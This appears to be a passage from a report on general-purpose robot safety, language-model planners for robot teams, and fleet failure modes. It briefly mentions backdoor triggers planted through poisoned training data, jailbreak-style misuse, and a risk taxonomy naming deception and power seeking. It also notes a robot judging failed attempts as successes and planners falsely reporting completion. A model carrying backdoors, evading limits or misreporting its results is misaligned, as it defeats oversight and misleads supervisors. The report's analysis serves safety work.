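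The closest comparison is with programs that human experts wrote for particular tasks. On seven simulated tasks, AMP1 succeeded in all 700 attempts, while the experts' programs succeeded in 82.6%. On two simulated household tasks, the scores were 96% and 54%. The simulator supplied exact distances and paused while the model calculated, which real work doesn't allow. Even so, these results weaken the assumption that a narrow controller is dependable because it is narrow. When a movement fails, AMP1 can work out why and try another, whereas a fixed program can't handle a problem its author didn't anticipate.

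The same flexibility makes the robot harder to contain. In one trial, the arm was 4 cm short of a mustard bottle, so AMP1 picked up a wooden spoon and used it to tip the bottle towards the arm, which nobody had programmed it to do. A bolted base limits an arm's reach, but a tool can extend it, so a fence has to allow for the longest object the arm could pick up.

One advantage of AMP1 for oversight is that it leaves readable code and written reasoning for each step, and its long pauses give a supervisor time to read them. Its own judgement of success is less useful, because in one set of simulated tasks it treated nearly all of its failed attempts as successes. The researchers mostly blame unclear scoring rules, but people at work also give instructions without saying what counts as finished.

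### The risks of an open-ended robot

A robot that accepts more kinds of instruction can go wrong in more ways. The full taxonomy by Sinha and colleagues covers much more than collisions:

| Group | Kind of risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual hazards | Physical | The robot drops something or hits a person |
| | Semantic | It serves peanuts to someone with an allergy |
| Misalignment | Bad reasoning | It plans to cut a building's power at the wrong time |
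| | Bad action | It crushes what it was supposed to pick up |
| | Reasoning and action disagree | It gives a sensible plan and does something else |
| | People feel unsafe | Nobody can predict where it will move |
| | Offensive behaviour | It makes a rude gesture |
| | Power seeking, deception, collusion | It sweeps rubbish under a rug |
| Adversarial actors | Misuse | Someone words a harmful request to get past its limits |
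| | Attacks on security and privacy | Someone sends it commands or copies its recordings |

Physical and semantic hazards differ mainly in how much they depend on context and how long the harm takes to appear. A scanner can stop an arm that is about to hit someone, but it can't detect the danger when a robot puts peanuts on the plate of someone with an allergy, where the harm comes later.

Attackers can also compromise a robot before anyone builds it, because developers often start with a model trained on web data that they can't fully inspect. If someone has planted examples in that data, a phrase such as "for testing only" might switch off the robot's safety behaviour. A single-task robot built from the same model could inherit the same weakness.

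A simple job doesn't remove the risk to privacy either. Sinha and colleagues cite a Roomba robot vacuum whose camera recorded a woman on the toilet in 2020, though the robot could do almost nothing except clean floors.

The taxonomy lists what could happen without estimating how often. It can help a company decide what to test, but it can't show that a generalist will cause more harm than a fleet.

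### Why nobody can test every case

Suppose a robot can perform 50 actions on 200 kinds of object in 20 settings. That gives 50 × 200 × 20 = 200,000 cases. At AMP1's average of 280 seconds, trying each case once would take one robot about 21 months of nonstop work.

One success also proves very little. To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1%, testers need about 300 successes in a row. Testing all 200,000 cases to that standard would take about 60 million trials. A robot that performs one action on ten kinds of carton in two settings has only 20 cases, so it needs about 6,000 trials.

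Each case also has many variations. In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) varied only an object's position, the table's height and the camera's viewpoint, which gave them hundreds of arrangements for each task. They ran 2,331 real-world trials on three tasks, but report that researchers typically run fewer than 15 per task. Even 15 successes out of 15 are compatible with a failure rate of 18%.

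Liao and colleagues reduced the number of trials needed by choosing each test based on the results so far. A statistical model predicts the robot's score for every untried arrangement and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. Testers then try an arrangement that should reduce the uncertainty most. With a budget of 100 trials, this typically saved 20 to 40 trials compared with random testing. That saving doesn't make 60 million trials feasible, and the model can still miss a rare danger that looks like a safe case.

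Tests can also go out of date. An extended version of AMP1 stores notes and code from earlier attempts. With practice, its success rate on a set of simulated two-armed tasks rose from 26.4% to 84.1% without any change to the underlying AI model. A robot that improved this way would no longer behave as it did when inspectors tested it. A company could freeze the notes after each inspection, but that would stop the improvement.

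Testing will leave gaps, so it would help if the robot could signal when it reached one. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) reports that generalist controllers don't normally do this and may move confidently in unfamiliar situations. The paper proposes training a few versions of the controller on the same data and measuring how much their proposed movements differ. Large differences suggest that the training didn't cover the situation. This method detected failures with an overall accuracy 8 percentage points higher than earlier methods. However, versions trained on the same data can agree on the same mistake.

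### Filters that override an unsafe action

A runtime safety filter checks each action before the robot carries it out and replaces any action it predicts will break a rule. Suppose the rule is to keep the robot's arm at least a minimum distance from a bottle. The margin *h* is the arm's distance from the bottle minus that minimum, so a negative *h* means the arm has broken the rule.

The current margin isn't enough, because a fast arm can still be clear of the bottle when it is already too late to stop. The filter therefore needs a second value, *V*, which is the smallest margin the arm will have from now on if it does everything possible to stay clear:

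*V*(*s*) = min{*h*(*s*), maxₐ *V*(*f*(*s*, *a*))}

Here *s* is the current state and *f*(*s*, *a*) is the state that follows action *a*. If the arm has 5 cm to spare but needs 8 cm to stop and can't steer away, *h* is 5 and *V* is −3.

Engineers can calculate *V* reliably for a simple system whose movements they can describe exactly. For a robot that works from camera images, they have to train a network to estimate *V*, which removes the guarantee. They have usually trained a new filter for each rule.

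Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, tested whether one filter could instead follow written rules such as "avoid the milk box". When the estimated margin for an action is too small, the filter considers alternatives and picks the one closest to the original action that it estimates to be safe. The researchers compared this general filter with sets of separate filters, each trained for one rule, in 50 simulated scenes per task. These are the results with camera images:

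| Task | Measure | No filter | Separate filters | General filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a block past obstacles | Collisions | 76% | 56% | 46% |
| | Task success | 100% | 54% | 40% |
| Wiping a table | Collisions | 84% | 58% | 72% |
| | Dirt removed | 62% | 6% | 6% |
| Stacking three blocks | Correct order | 0% | 74% | 80% |
| | Task success | 0% | 34% | 52% |

The unfiltered controller ignored the rules, and in the stacking task the researchers set it up to reach for the wrong block first. The general filter did better at stacking, perhaps because what it learned about one colour helped with the others. Separate filters were safer at wiping, especially when given the objects' exact positions. Their collision rate was then 18%, compared with 48% for the general filter. In the first task, the difference between 56% and 46% is only five collisions in 50 scenes, so it may be due to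 chance.

Neither kind of filter would be acceptable near people. With camera images, the robot still collided with a forbidden object in about half of the runs or more, and the filters kept it from doing nearly all of the wiping. In another test, with the block-moving task, the general filter's collision rate rose from 26% with familiar obstacles to 52% with new ones. But separate filters scale poorly, because every new rule needs another filter and nobody can list all the rules for an open-ended job.

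The general filter also processed its images with part of π0.5. If π0.5 controlled the robot as well, the filter wouldn't be an independent check, because both could fail to detect the same object.

### Broad knowledge as a brake

The best argument for a generalist's safety is that it may recognise a danger its designers never listed. A model with broad knowledge might recognise a battery leaking beside its work and stop or ask for help, whereas a small network that has only learned to put pegs in holes could not recognise the leak. AMP1's success with the hammer shows that such knowledge can affect what a robot does, although none of the AMP1 tests involved a real danger.

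The same breadth increases what people can tell the robot to do. Ai and colleagues asked π0.7 to reverse a habit from its training by putting rubbish in the bin for dirty dishes and the dishes in the rubbish. It did this much more successfully than earlier models. Owners want a robot to follow their instructions, but this result also means that good habits from training won't necessarily stop it from carrying out a harmful order. The robot could also cause harm that the user didn't intend, if it misread a vague request and had the skill to act on its interpretation.

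A company can use a broad model's knowledge without giving the model so much control, by letting it veto actions but never override a fence, a force limit or a certified stop. Tabbara and colleagues tested whether eleven vision-language models could tell from images that a robot had broken a rule. The best, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, detected 56.4% of violations and wrongly reported one in 4.8% of the acceptable scenes, though newer models may do better. Gemini missed too many violations to be the only safeguard, but alongside physical limits, it could catch some dangers that a fence can't. The company would have to use it sparingly, because at one check a second, a false-alarm rate of 4.8% would wrongly stop a robot about three times a minute.

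## Language models as planners for mixed robot teams

A company can also keep its specialised robots and make a general AI model their planner. Someone types a request, and the model decides which robot does what. Researchers have built many such planners since 2024, mostly for small robot teams, and have described the planners' failures in some detail.

### From a request to robot commands

Borate, Rai B and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Based Generalizable Hierarchical Task Planning and Execution for Heterogeneous Robot Teams*, present CoMuRoS, in which one language model, the Task Manager, directs the team. One experiment used Go2, a four-legged robot that carries things on its back, Waffle, a small wheeled robot with an arm, and Burger, a wheeled robot without one. A user wanted Go2 to deliver a green object and Waffle to approach a bottle. CoMuRoS handles such a request in five steps:

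1. The Task Manager splits the request into tasks. It decides whether the robots can work independently, must take turns or must move together, and it can reject a task as infeasible.
2. It matches tasks to robots, using a file that lists each robot's abilities and the rules of the site.
3. It sends each robot a command in ordinary language and holds back any task that has to wait for another.
4. Each robot has its own language model, which turns the command into a short Python program built from ready-made functions, such as finding an object or reaching for it.
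5. The robots report each task as completed, in progress or interrupted, and watch for events that might affect the plan.

Midway through the delivery, someone deliberately knocked the green object off Go2's back. Burger detected and reported the fall, and the Task Manager made a new plan. Waffle's arm couldn't reach the back of a standing Go2, so the plan had Go2 sit down first. Waffle put the object back, Go2 completed the delivery, and Waffle returned to its interrupted task with the bottle. In a separate test, Burger saw a red object land in front of it and correctly ignored it.

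A chat window shows the user's commands, the reported events and each new plan in order, so a supervisor can see why a plan changed. It doesn't show the Python programs, which determine what the robots do.

### Other ways to divide the planning

Rivera, Byrd and colleagues (2025), in *FLEET*, leave less to the language model. It writes a list of tasks, with their durations and the order they require, and scores each robot from 0 to 1 for its suitability for each task. A conventional scheduler then chooses the robots and start times. Its main constraints are

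Σᵢ *x*ᵢⱼ = 1,  *x*ᵢⱼ ≤ *g*ᵢⱼ,  *s*ⱼ ≥ *s*ₖ + *d*ₖ

Here *x*ᵢⱼ is 1 if robot *i* gets task *j*, and *g*ᵢⱼ is 1 if that robot has the necessary abilities. Task *j* starts at time *s*ⱼ, and task *k*, which has to come first, starts at *s*ₖ and lasts for *d*ₖ. Every task therefore gets exactly one capable robot and starts only after the tasks that must come before it have finished. Other constraints prevent a robot from doing two tasks at once. Among the schedules that meet these constraints, the software mainly looks for the one that finishes earliest. If it finds no schedule in time, it uses an auction instead.

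The scheduler depends on the model's list of which tasks must come before others. Suppose one carrier needs three minutes to remove bleach from a shelf, and another needs four minutes to put ammonia there. If the model records that the bleach must go first, the job takes seven minutes. If it omits this, the scheduler sends both carriers at once and the job takes four minutes, so the dangerous schedule scores better than the safe one.

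*DynaHMRC* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives each robot its own language model instead of using a permanent central planner. The robots begin by describing their abilities to one another. Each robot then proposes a division of the work and argues that it should lead, and the robots vote. The winner's proposal guides the team, but each robot chooses its own next action from a short list. The robots discuss their progress at regular intervals, and the leader revises the plan.

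*Persistent LLM Orchestration of Heterogeneous Robot Teams via Partial Delegation* (Mendoza, Tuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner for work with no clear end, such as searching a city during a fire. The language model assigns some drones to an established search method, which keeps them moving around the map without further instructions. It writes tasks for the other robots, and an optimal-assignment calculation determines which ground robot does each one. Whenever something important changes, the model receives a new summary of the situation instead of the full history. The summary includes how long ago a robot last saw each area, because otherwise the model tends to treat a search as finished once the robots have covered the map.

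### How the designs performed

| Design | Test | Success | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoMuRoS | Three real robots recover a dropped object | 9 of 10 trials | None |
| CoMuRoS | A real arm and three wheeled robots deliver a ball | 8 of 8, and 5 of 5 when a person had to help | None |
| CoMuRoS | Written plans for 22 scenarios | 91% correct with the best of eight models | None |
| FLEET | Two simulated agents do household tasks | 59% | 57% for SMART-LLM, 28% for a decentralised planner |
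| DynaHMRC | Simulated teams with four kinds of robot | 86% with GPT-4o, 96% with a small fine-tuned model | 56% for COHERENT, a central planner |
| DynaHMRC | Three real robots find and move objects | 5 of 8 with GPT-4o, 8 of 8 with the small model | 4 of 8 for CoELA, another decentralised design |
| Persistent orchestrator | Simulated drones and ground robots, five runs | 98.1% of people rescued | 89% for SPINE-HT, 32.5% for an adapted CoMuRoS |

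The tests differ too much for us to rank the four designs. They are also small, and nine successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate from about 56% to almost 100%. Rivera and colleagues also tried FLEET on two real Spot robots, one with a thermal camera and one with an ordinary camera, but did not report a success rate.

The adapted CoMuRoS did badly in the fire because it often assigned its drones to escort people and stopped exploring once the team had seen every area. But Mendoza and colleagues rebuilt it for their simulator without some of its original features, including the models that judge which events matter. The 32.5% result is therefore better evidence against planning only in response to events than against CoMuRoS as a whole.

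DynaHMRC outperformed COHERENT, which seems to favour letting robots negotiate among themselves over using a central planner. Yu and colleagues report a case in which COHERENT misjudged the team's progress and left every robot idle while an object was still missing. But the city fire orchestrator is also central, and it rescued far more people with a short summary (98.1%) than with its full history (83.1%). COHERENT receives the full history, so long prompts may explain part of its poor performance. Yu and colleagues argue that any central summary can lose details that matter to one robot, such as a failed grasp. Still, a central planner is useful for oversight because it produces one plan that a person can inspect.

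### Recurring failures

Much of this research builds on *PARTNR* (Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 100,000 household tasks in simulated homes. In its experiments, language models controlled a robot and a simulated person who had to work together. The pair completed 73% of the tasks when the simulator carried out their actions perfectly and gave them exact information about their surroundings. Success dropped to 57% with learned skills, which sometimes fail, and to 30% when the models also had to rely on ordinary object recognition.

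People completed 93%, but they looked at the simulated rooms themselves, so the gap between 30% and 93% isn't only a difference in planning.

The models did steps in the wrong order, left some undone and reversed others they had already completed. Success was 27% lower on tasks with a required order than on tasks without constraints, and 20% lower on tasks that only one of the partners could do in full. Two separately controlled agents took longer than one agent alone, averaging 3,295 simulation steps against 2,519, partly because they repeated each other's work. One model directing both agents averaged 2,298. Real people were faster in pairs than alone, but a robot partner made them 13% to 40% slower.

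Rivera and colleagues later used PARTNR to test which of these problems a scheduler can fix. Adding one to a basic planner raised success on ordered tasks from 26% to 49%, but only from 25% to 27% on tasks that depended on different abilities. A scheduler can enforce an order but can't determine which robot suits a task. When the language model also scored the robots' suitability, success on the ability-dependent tasks rose to 67%. These percentages aren't comparable with the 2024 results because they come from different models and a different selection of tasks. SMART-LLM, which lets one language model allocate everything, was nearly as good as FLEET overall and slightly better on ordered tasks. The scheduler's clearest benefit may be that people can check its inputs.

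Yu and colleagues found other failures in teams that share control. In one, a mobile robot put an object within reach of a fixed arm and then tried to pick it up again, just as the arm was about to take it. In another, a mobile robot with an arm waited for its partner to finish searching, although it could have helped. In a third, a drone asked a fixed arm to open a refrigerator that the arm couldn't reach. Needless waiting is hard for a supervisor to spot because it looks much like a robot waiting its turn.

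Language-model planners often recover poorly from failures. In the simulations, DynaHMRC with GPT-4o succeeded in 82% of tasks when nothing changed, but in only 60% when a robot dropped out without warning. The small model's success rate fell only from 85% to 79%, but without feedback on whether its actions had worked, the model succeeded in 52% of tasks even when nothing changed. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-HBT*, try to contain failures by having each robot look for a solution among its own actions first and ask a central allocator for help only if it finds none.

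Newer models still have trouble with coordination. *AgentWorld* (2026) tested four language models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, on long tasks for simulated agents. On tasks that required close coordination, the models' success rates ranged from 0% to 50%. Today's strongest models, none of which were tested, would probably do better. Other researchers have studied what partners know about each other. *LLawCo* (2026) adds direct communication to PARTNR, and *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026) uses one of its planners to study what kind of information about a partner is useful.

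### What plan checks can catch

Giving the planner better information can reduce these errors. *Physical Agentic AI* (Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a simulated drone and ground vehicle and on a real humanoid and four-legged robot, telling the planner the robots' skills, the named locations and the rules for the job. The planner then invented fewer impossible actions, but more than 20% of the commands that reached the robots were still invalid.

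A separate program with fixed rules reduced that figure to zero and blocked every fault that the researchers deliberately introduced. Before each command, it confirms that:

- the robot has the skill
- the details are valid and match the request
- this is the next permitted step
- the robot is in the right state
- any information that another robot was supposed to supply has arrived

The last check is necessary because some facts don't exist when the model writes the plan. For example, a ground vehicle's destination may depend on what a drone finds.

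The second check deals with a less obvious problem, which is that better-informed planners sometimes replaced an impossible action with a plausible wrong one. If someone asks for a delivery to bay 9 and the map has no bay 9, a planner might choose bay 4, which is a valid destination. Liu and colleagues forbid such substitutions.

*Correctness Boundaries of Typed Plans for Natural-Language Robot Fleet Control* (Tuzov, Vizitei and colleagues, 2026) documents mistakes that checks can miss in a system with 20 simulated robots. Three saved plans sent an extra robot to a pickup that already had one. Each order was valid on its own, so only a rule that compared the orders could find the mistake. In another case, an operator asked for a column, and the model arranged the robots side by side in a line 4.5 m wide. The plan passed its format check and the robots got into formation. The route planner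 then found no path wide enough for them, but in an open hall nothing would have stopped the wrong formation.

Reports of success can also be wrong. The software once reported that all robots had arrived while one was still at its starting point, because a new plan had dropped that robot from the list. The separate test for a completed delivery checked only that the same robot had been in the pickup zone and later in the drop-off zone, so an empty robot could have passed. A supervisor should compare the result with the original request, since the latest plan may have left part of it out.

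| Check | Can catch | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Plan format | An unknown command or a missing destination | A valid order to the wrong robot |
| Formal constraints | Steps out of order or two tasks at once for one robot | A rule that nobody wrote down |
| Simulation | A collision or a gap too narrow for the load | A wet floor that isn't in the simulator |
| Fixed rules before each command | A carrier that leaves before it has been loaded | A harmful plan made of permitted steps |
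| Human approval | A harmful purpose, such as bleach beside ammonia | A detail the plan doesn't show, or a later change |

Formal verification can prove that a plan obeys its written rules, but someone has to write those rules. In *As You Wish* (2026), a second language model writes them for farm robots. This saves experts work, but the proof is of little use if both models misinterpret the request in the same way.

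Simulation fails to catch some impossible tasks too. Chang and colleagues used a simulator to discard impossible household tasks, but they still needed people to try the rest, some of which required an object to be in two places at once.

Human approval can work if it isn't needed too often. The fire simulation represents almost 14 hours, during which the orchestrator made about 32 plans, or one every 26 minutes. Without the search method that directs some of the drones, it made 62, or one every 13 minutes. A person could read plans at either rate, although people in a burning street might not be able to wait for approval. DynaHMRC's actions are much harder to approve in advance because every robot keeps choosing its next step.

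Checks can also make a planner too cautious. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) calls this "overcompliance" and warns that it disrupts useful work. If most alarms are needless, supervisors have a reason to switch the checks off.

### Where the generality goes

If one general planner directs a fleet of narrow machines, the fleet may be about as general as the planner. CoMuRoS (Borate et al.) supports this, because it used the same core instructions for written scenarios from baggage handling to fire rescue and changed only the file that describes the robots and the site. A company that runs such a fleet has moved generality from the robot's body to the planner, which is close to Drexler's warning about orchestrators that can do little themselves but direct enormous resources.

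However, a mixed team doesn't always need a general planner. DynaHMRC's small model, fine-tuned for three kinds of job, did better overall than GPT-4o. It did slightly worse only when the goal changed partway through, with 80% success compared with GPT-4o's 83%. A warehouse whose work rarely changes could use a narrow planner like this and have a person take over when something unusual happens.

The robots themselves can also be partly general. In both CoMuRoS and DynaHMRC, each robot has its own language model, so only its body and list of actions are specialised.

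A planner can't override a robot's physical limits, but it can get around them by using another robot. CoMuRoS, for example, had Go2 sit down so that Waffle could reach its back. A planner can also use people. When the ball missed its box and no robot could pick it up, the Task Manager assigned the job to the user. A safety assessment therefore has to cover what the robots and the people near them could do together, which is much more than what each can do separately.

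A list of approved commands also still works, as long as a separate program enforces it. Enforcement is harder if the robots' own models write Python, because unrestricted code can do more than call approved functions. The list also limits single steps rather than whole plans. DynaHMRC's most versatile robot has only seven kinds of action, but a sequence of ten can be arranged in about 282 million ways, even before counting the choice of objects and places, which is too many for anyone to approve in advance. DynaHMRC's robots also learned one rule of their job only by breaking it and reading the feedback. That is acceptable in a simulated kitchen, but not if the rule protects someone's hand.

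A protective stop also works if it doesn't depend on the planner or the network. But CoMuRoS puts interrupted tasks back into the plan, so it could treat a safety stop as another interruption and send a second robot to finish the job. The second robot's scanner might stop it as well, but a scanner can't detect every reason for stopping the first. If a step fails, Liu and colleagues' program ends the mission and reports the failure, which is less convenient but safer. A company that wants automatic recovery could at least require a person to approve resuming any task that a safety stop or a supervisor has interrupted.

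Under a general planner, a supervisor can no longer infer much about what the fleet will do from each machine's job. In an ordinary warehouse, a carrier moves shelves for a few known reasons. With a general planner, the same trip could be part of almost any task someone has requested, so the fleet's risk assessment becomes as open-ended as a humanoid's. The robots also stop being independent of one another, since one wrong belief in a central planner can affect all of them. Decentralised control avoids that weakness, but messages between robots are a route for interference, and *PAC-BENCH* (2026) found that software agents consistently did worse with adversarial partners.

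Unlike a VLA, a general planner produces commands that a program or a person can check before anything moves. A company can have that advantage without specialist robots. Liu and colleagues applied the same kind of check to a humanoid, which the planner could use only through approved skills, such as picking up a named object and placing it somewhere. If the check fails, however, a carrier can still only drive and lift, while the humanoid can use its hands on whatever it can reach.

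## How faults spread and unplanned behaviour arises in groups

Suppose a warehouse has ten robots, and each fails on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one robot fails on a given day is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, and the chance that all ten fail is 0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰, which is too small to plan for. But if a tenth of each robot's failures come from a cause that affects all ten, such as a bad software update, the chance that all ten fail on the same day rises to about 0.1%, or roughly one day every three years.

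If the robots are specialists and every carton has to pass through all ten, a single failure stops the work, so the 9.6% would mean stoppages on about 35 days a year. If they are interchangeable generalists, a single failure reduces capacity by a tenth. The 0.1% matters more for the generalists, because on those days they have no backup left.

### The beta-factor model

Engineers usually estimate this risk with the beta-factor model. Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, divides a machine's failure rate λ into an independent part and a part with a shared cause:

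λ = λ_I + λ_C,  β = λ_C / λ

Beta (β) is the fraction of a machine's failures that come from shared causes. The table applies the model to the ten robots, each of which still fails on 1% of days.

| β | All ten fail on a given day | Average time between such days | At least one fails on a given day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻²⁰ | practically never | 9.6% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 27 years | 9.5% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 2.7 years | 8.7% |
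| 50% | 0.5% | 200 days | 5.4% |

Shared causes make robots fail together, so failures happen on fewer days but involve more robots at once. They also limit how much backups help. If each robot fails on 1% of days and failures are independent, two robots will both fail on 0.01% of days and three will all fail on 0.0001%. If shared causes account for 10% of each robot's failures (β = 10%), those figures rise to 0.11% and 0.10%, so a third robot barely reduces the risk of all of them failing together.

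The model dates from 1974, when engineers in the nuclear industry needed a simple way to assess duplicated safety equipment. The international safety standard IEC 61508 now includes a checklist for estimating β, covering factors such as physical separation, training and the use of different technologies. According to Rausand, this gives a β between 0.5% and 5% for the electronics that make decisions, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and the parts that carry out the decisions.

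These ranges may be a poor guide to robots that run neural networks. Govardhan Rao (2026), in *Towards an Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems*, notes that the checklist still doesn't cover newer technologies such as AI, because a 2024 revision of part of the standard left it unchanged. Her analysis of railway safety data also found that most common-cause failures came from how people operated the equipment, whereas the standard concentrates on design. If ten robots share one network, the checklist is little help in deciding whether β is 10% or 50%.

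The model also assumes that a shared cause disables every machine in the group. A real shared cause might disable only three out of ten, and in a mixed fleet the effect would depend on which three machines failed.

### What different robots can share

Rausand distinguishes the root cause, which explains why one machine failed, from the coupling factor, which explains why others failed too. Coupling factors are similarities between the machines, and his list includes software, maintenance staff, procedures and location as well as hardware. An unloader, a carrier and a humanoid may have no motors in common and still share most of the factors in this table.

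| Shared element | Example of a joint failure | Partial defence |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Several kinds of robot fail to recognise the same transparent bag | Run the monitor on a different model |
| Update | Every robot brakes late after the same change | Update one robot of each kind first |
| Map | Carriers and cleaning robots both plan routes through a new wall | Compare the map with live sensor data |
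| Network | Every robot stops when the connection fails | Let each robot reach a safe parking place without it |
| Maintenance | One technician sets all the scanners too high | Have someone else check them |

Failures with a shared cause don't have to happen at the same time. Rausand gives the example of gas detectors in a humid room, where the humidity may cause them all to fail, but long after one another. Dust could do the same to a fleet's scanners. Someone who repaired them one at a time, over several weeks, might never realise that the failures had the same cause.

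A robot can also belong to several groups, since it may share its map with the carriers and its base model with the arms. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapts the beta factor model for software so that one component can have a separate β for each group it belongs to. A company could begin more simply by listing every model, map, network and update service, and noting which robots would stop or misbehave if each one went wrong.

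Robots with different bodies can share a flaw, so their failures aren't necessarily independent. In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a serious weakness in the Bluetooth set-up of several robots from the Chinese maker Unitree. It affected both humanoids and four-legged machines, including the Go2, the model that carried objects in the CoMuRoS experiments. An attacker nearby could take full control of a robot, which could then attack others within range.

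Buying from two makers reduces the risk of a complete stoppage only if each maker's robots can do the other's work. Suppose five of the ten robots come from each maker, with a β of 10% within each group and no shared causes of failure between the groups. All ten then fail together on about one day in a million, but one group or the other fails completely on 0.2% of days. If both groups can do the same work, the company keeps half its capacity on those days. If one group carries shelves and the other picks goods, the work stops on those days, twice as often as when the whole fleet came from one maker.

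Shared software can cause trouble even when nothing fails, because copies that reason alike tend to make the same choice. In an experiment from *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine software agents had to divide themselves between two resources. A group could complete all eight of its jobs only if at least six agents chose resource A and at least two chose B. When every agent in a group received a different random number, nine of the 24 groups managed this, although total requests for A hardly changed (158 compared with 160 out of 216). The different numbers mixed the choices within each group. A fleet manager could do something similar by giving identical robots different preferences for aisles or charging times.

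### Faults that arise between machines

A fleet with *n* kinds of machine has up to *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of kinds that can affect each other, so three kinds have up to three pairs and ten have up to 45. The actual number may be lower, because an unloader at one end of a building may never meet an arm at the other. A central fleet manager reduces the number of software connections to one for each kind, but the machines can still block each other's aisles or set off each other's scanners.

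Ten identical generalists have no interfaces between kinds of robot, which makes testing much easier, but they still form 45 pairs that could collide or reach for the same tote. Testing every pair isn't enough for either arrangement, because a deadlock may require three robots, and ten kinds of machine can form 120 groups of three.

Feedback can turn a small error into a large one even when every machine follows its instructions. Suppose loading bay A has ten more carriers than it needs. Every minute, the fleet manager checks the latest report and moves away any excess carriers or brings in any that are missing. The table gives the excess at bay A, rounded to whole carriers, with negative numbers for a shortage.

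| Minute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report is current | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Report is two minutes old | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | −10 | −20 | −20 | −10 | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Same delay, but only a quarter moves | 10 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Because of the delay, the manager keeps sending carriers away after the excess has gone, then overcorrects in the other direction, and the swings grow. If it moves only a quarter of the reported number each minute, the fleet adjusts more slowly but settles down. No test of a single carrier would reveal the problem, and a test of the whole fleet would miss it if the test network were faster than the real one.

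A failure can also spread by shifting work onto other machines, which Rausand calls a cascading failure. If three carriers share 100 trips an hour and each can make 40, they have capacity to spare. When one breaks down, the other two need to make 50 each, so they fall behind, skip charging and may soon run flat. This looks like a common-cause failure in the records, but the fleet manager has to reduce the work when it loses a robot, whereas a shared fault would call for separating the machines.

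### When a half-broken robot is worse than a dead one

Researchers often describe robot swarms, large groups of simple robots without a central controller, as naturally robust because they contain many spares. Bjerknes and Winfield tested this in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, using ten small wheeled robots that had to move together towards an infrared beacon.

Each of these robots could detect only whether the beacon's light was reaching it or another robot was in the way, and none could tell where the beacon was. Robots in the light kept slightly further from their neighbours than robots in the shade, and this small difference made the whole group drift towards the beacon. This emergent behaviour is useful, and it requires at least five working robots.

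The researchers then made robots fail in two ways. A completely failed robot became an obstacle that the others drove around. A partly failed robot lost its motors but kept signalling, so its neighbours still treated it as part of the group and tried to stay close. The table shows the average time the rest of the swarm took to get away, over ten runs of each case.

| Failure | Average time to get away |
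|---|---|
| Failed robot causes no delay (calculated for comparison) | 328 s |
| One dead robot | 387 s |
| Two dead robots | 453 s |
| One robot with dead motors that still signals | 879 s |
| Two such robots | 1,279 s, and the swarm reached the beacon in only 6 of 10 runs |

Even in the six successful runs with two partly failed robots, up to three healthy ones stayed behind with them.

Adding robots makes this worse. Bjerknes and Winfield found that the swarm's speed falls in proportion to 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of robots, while its width grows in proportion to √*N*. The time needed to leave a failed robot behind is distance divided by speed, so it grows in proportion to *N*. Ten robots need 879 seconds, and forty would need almost an hour. A larger swarm also has more failures. If each robot runs for eight hours on average before failing, and the swarm can cope with at most 10%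 of its robots being faulty, a swarm of 40 has only about a 50% chance of coping. Tripling the average to 24 hours raises the number of robots a swarm can have while staying 90% reliable from 20 to 70.

The 10% limit comes from trials with ten robots, and the calculation treats every failure as the worst kind, so the exact sizes are uncertain. But the trials are enough to show that adding robots does not always make a group more reliable.

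*Swarm Performance Indicators* (2023) gives another example, in which 25 simulated robots deliver items in a fixed order. The swarm tolerates up to two robots that can't pick anything up, but not even one that picks up an item and then fails to deliver it, because every later item has to wait.

Most warehouse fleets have a central manager and would easily handle a carrier that stops working completely. A carrier that still reports "ready" after its lift has jammed is a bigger problem, because the manager keeps giving it work. Supervisors should therefore compare what robots report with what they have moved, and remove any robot they doubt early. Many faults also develop gradually, and in tests reported in *Anticipating Degradation* (2025), repairing swarm robots before a predicted fault worked at least as well as waiting for the fault in almost every case.

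### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Robots directed by language models can also fail as a group in ways similar to how human organisations fail. The best evidence so far comes from software agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks with tools such as a file system.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on tasks that set safety against cost. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people to meet the safety goal, which already brings the average cost to $1,445.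 The agents therefore had to choose between the two goals.

Each team had a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. The manager split the program into eight parts and gave one to each programmer. The programmers couldn't talk to one another. The researchers tested five of Anthropic's Claude models and ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the team's program detected sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 and 1 for the two weaker models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from its model's capability or from the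 team's results on another job.

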